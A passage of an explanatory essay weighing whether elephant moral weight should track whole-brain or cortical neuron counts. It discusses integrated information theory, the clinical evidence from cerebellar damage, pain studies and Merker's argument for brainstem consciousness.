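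| Cortex | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Outside the cortex and cerebellum | 1.1 | 0.13 |

An elephant would matter three times as much as a person if moral weight were proportional to the number of neurons in the whole brain, but a third as much if it were proportional to the number in the cerebral cortex. Choosing between these measures requires a view about which neurons contribute to experience, which can't be derived from the counts.

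Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a reason to exclude the cerebellum. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it forms a unified whole. Cutting a system into parts can reduce how much its present state reveals about its past and future. The information lost at the least damaging cut is the system's integrated information, written Φ (phi). In the cerebellum, signals mostly flow one way through many similar modules that have little effect on one another, so separating them would lose little information and Φ should be low. The cortex has dense connections in both directions, so its Φ should be high.

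Clinical evidence supports the same conclusion. People with severe cerebellar damage are awake and describe their experiences much as others do, whereas widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus can leave a person with no sign of awareness. This argument is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on a disputed theory. However, it doesn't independently confirm the theory, since Tononi knew about these patients when he developed it.

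Nobody can calculate Φ for a cerebellum. Even counting only cuts into two parts, a system of 20 elements can be divided in 524,287 ways, and a system of 300 in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. The argument therefore depends on a simplified picture of the wiring, which leaves out the parallel fibres that cross between modules and the axons that the deep nuclei send back to the cerebellar cortex. The theory also has consequences that many people find absurd. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing useful. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

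Even if the theory is right, it doesn't support counting cortical neurons instead. Φ depends on how neurons are connected, so two cortices with the same number of neurons could have very different Φ.

The clinical evidence is also limited because a patient's report that she is conscious is weak evidence of how strong or pleasant her experiences are, which is what matters for welfare. Schmahmann and Sherman found changes in emotion after cerebellar damage, and painful stimuli reliably activate the cerebellum in scans, although this activation may only reflect the input it receives. In 2014, Ruth Ruscheweyh and colleagues reported that people who had suffered cerebellar strokes found painful heat more intense than healthy people did. The cerebellum may therefore affect suffering, but the stroke result is the opposite of what we would expect if each neuron added to the strength of an experience.

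Some researchers doubt that the cortex is the right place to count either. In 2007, the neuroscientist Björn Merker described children born with almost no cortex who still smiled, laughed and showed distress in response to events around them. He argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness. Other researchers reply that such behaviour could occur without experience, or that the children's remaining cortex might be enough to support consciousness. If Merker is right, the most relevant neurons are among those in the last row of the table, where the counts for elephants and people are almost equal.
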